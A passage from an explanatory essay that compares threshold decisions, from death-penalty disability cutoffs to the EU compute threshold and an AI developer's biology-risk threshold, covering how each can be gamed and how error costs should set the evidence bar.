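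In November, Anthropic released a new model in two versions and again decided that it had not crossed CB-2. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes passages from Anthropic's assessment about an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to produce a research plan. Regardless of how good the plans were, most participants thought they could not have finished without the model: 13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

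Sixteen hours is about two working days, so by this estimate the model made the teams more than seven times faster. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic gave more weight to this poor judgement than to the time saved. That is reasonable under the definition of CB-2, which concerns replacing an expert rather than saving one time.

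Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Without a number fixed in advance, Anthropic can explain almost any result as falling short. The 1941 scale for psychiatric patients suggests a partial remedy. Anthropic could keep the expert ratings but decide beforehand how to combine them and what total would trigger the stronger safeguards. This rule would be more consistent, but nobody could check it against past outcomes the way Burgess checked his.

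Outside reviewers who see more of the evidence can reach a different conclusion from the developer's. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerned another of Anthropic's thresholds, drew on unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a trust that oversees Anthropic could request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

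### Who pays for a mistake

These decisions differ in who suffers from an error, who can challenge it and who can manipulate the score:

| Decision | Who bears an error | Can anyone appeal? | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | The defendant, irreversibly | Yes, through the courts | Deliberately doing badly on the test |
| College admission | Mostly the applicant | Rarely, but applicants can try other colleges | Coaching, retakes, withholding scores |
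| EU compute threshold | The developer if the model is safe, the public if a dangerous model escapes the rules | Yes, the developer can | Stopping training just below the threshold |
| Developer's own threshold | Mostly the public if the developer misses a danger | The public has no formal appeal | Choosing favourable tests, experts or definitions |

Some gaming is easy to prevent. A defendant facing execution has a reason to score badly, but Smith's first two scores were from 1979 and 1982, long before the murder. The EU counts computation used to produce artificial training data and to refine a model before release, so a developer can't avoid the threshold simply by dividing the work into stages. Gaming is harder to prevent when a developer writes its own threshold, a power that defendants and applicants don't have over their cutoffs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated CB-2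 threshold among the year's changes, though the update may have been an improvement.

The costs of the two possible mistakes should affect how much evidence a decision requires. If a missed case costs M and a false alarm costs F, it makes sense to act whenever the probability of a real case is above

F ÷ (F + M)

Alabama requires a defendant to show that disability is more likely than not. This sets the threshold at 50%, as if executing a disabled person were no worse than giving a life sentence to someone the state could have executed. If it were nine times worse, the right threshold would be 10%, close to the 9% chance of disability for a defendant with a single score of 73.

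The same reasoning supports strong safeguards on an AI model that probably hasn't crossed a threshold. If a missed danger would do 99 times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards, a 1% chance of that danger is enough to justify them. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos 5.1 when it restricted access to some of the model's biology capabilities, even though it had decided the model fell short of CB-2. However, safeguards can also block researchers trying to cure diseases.
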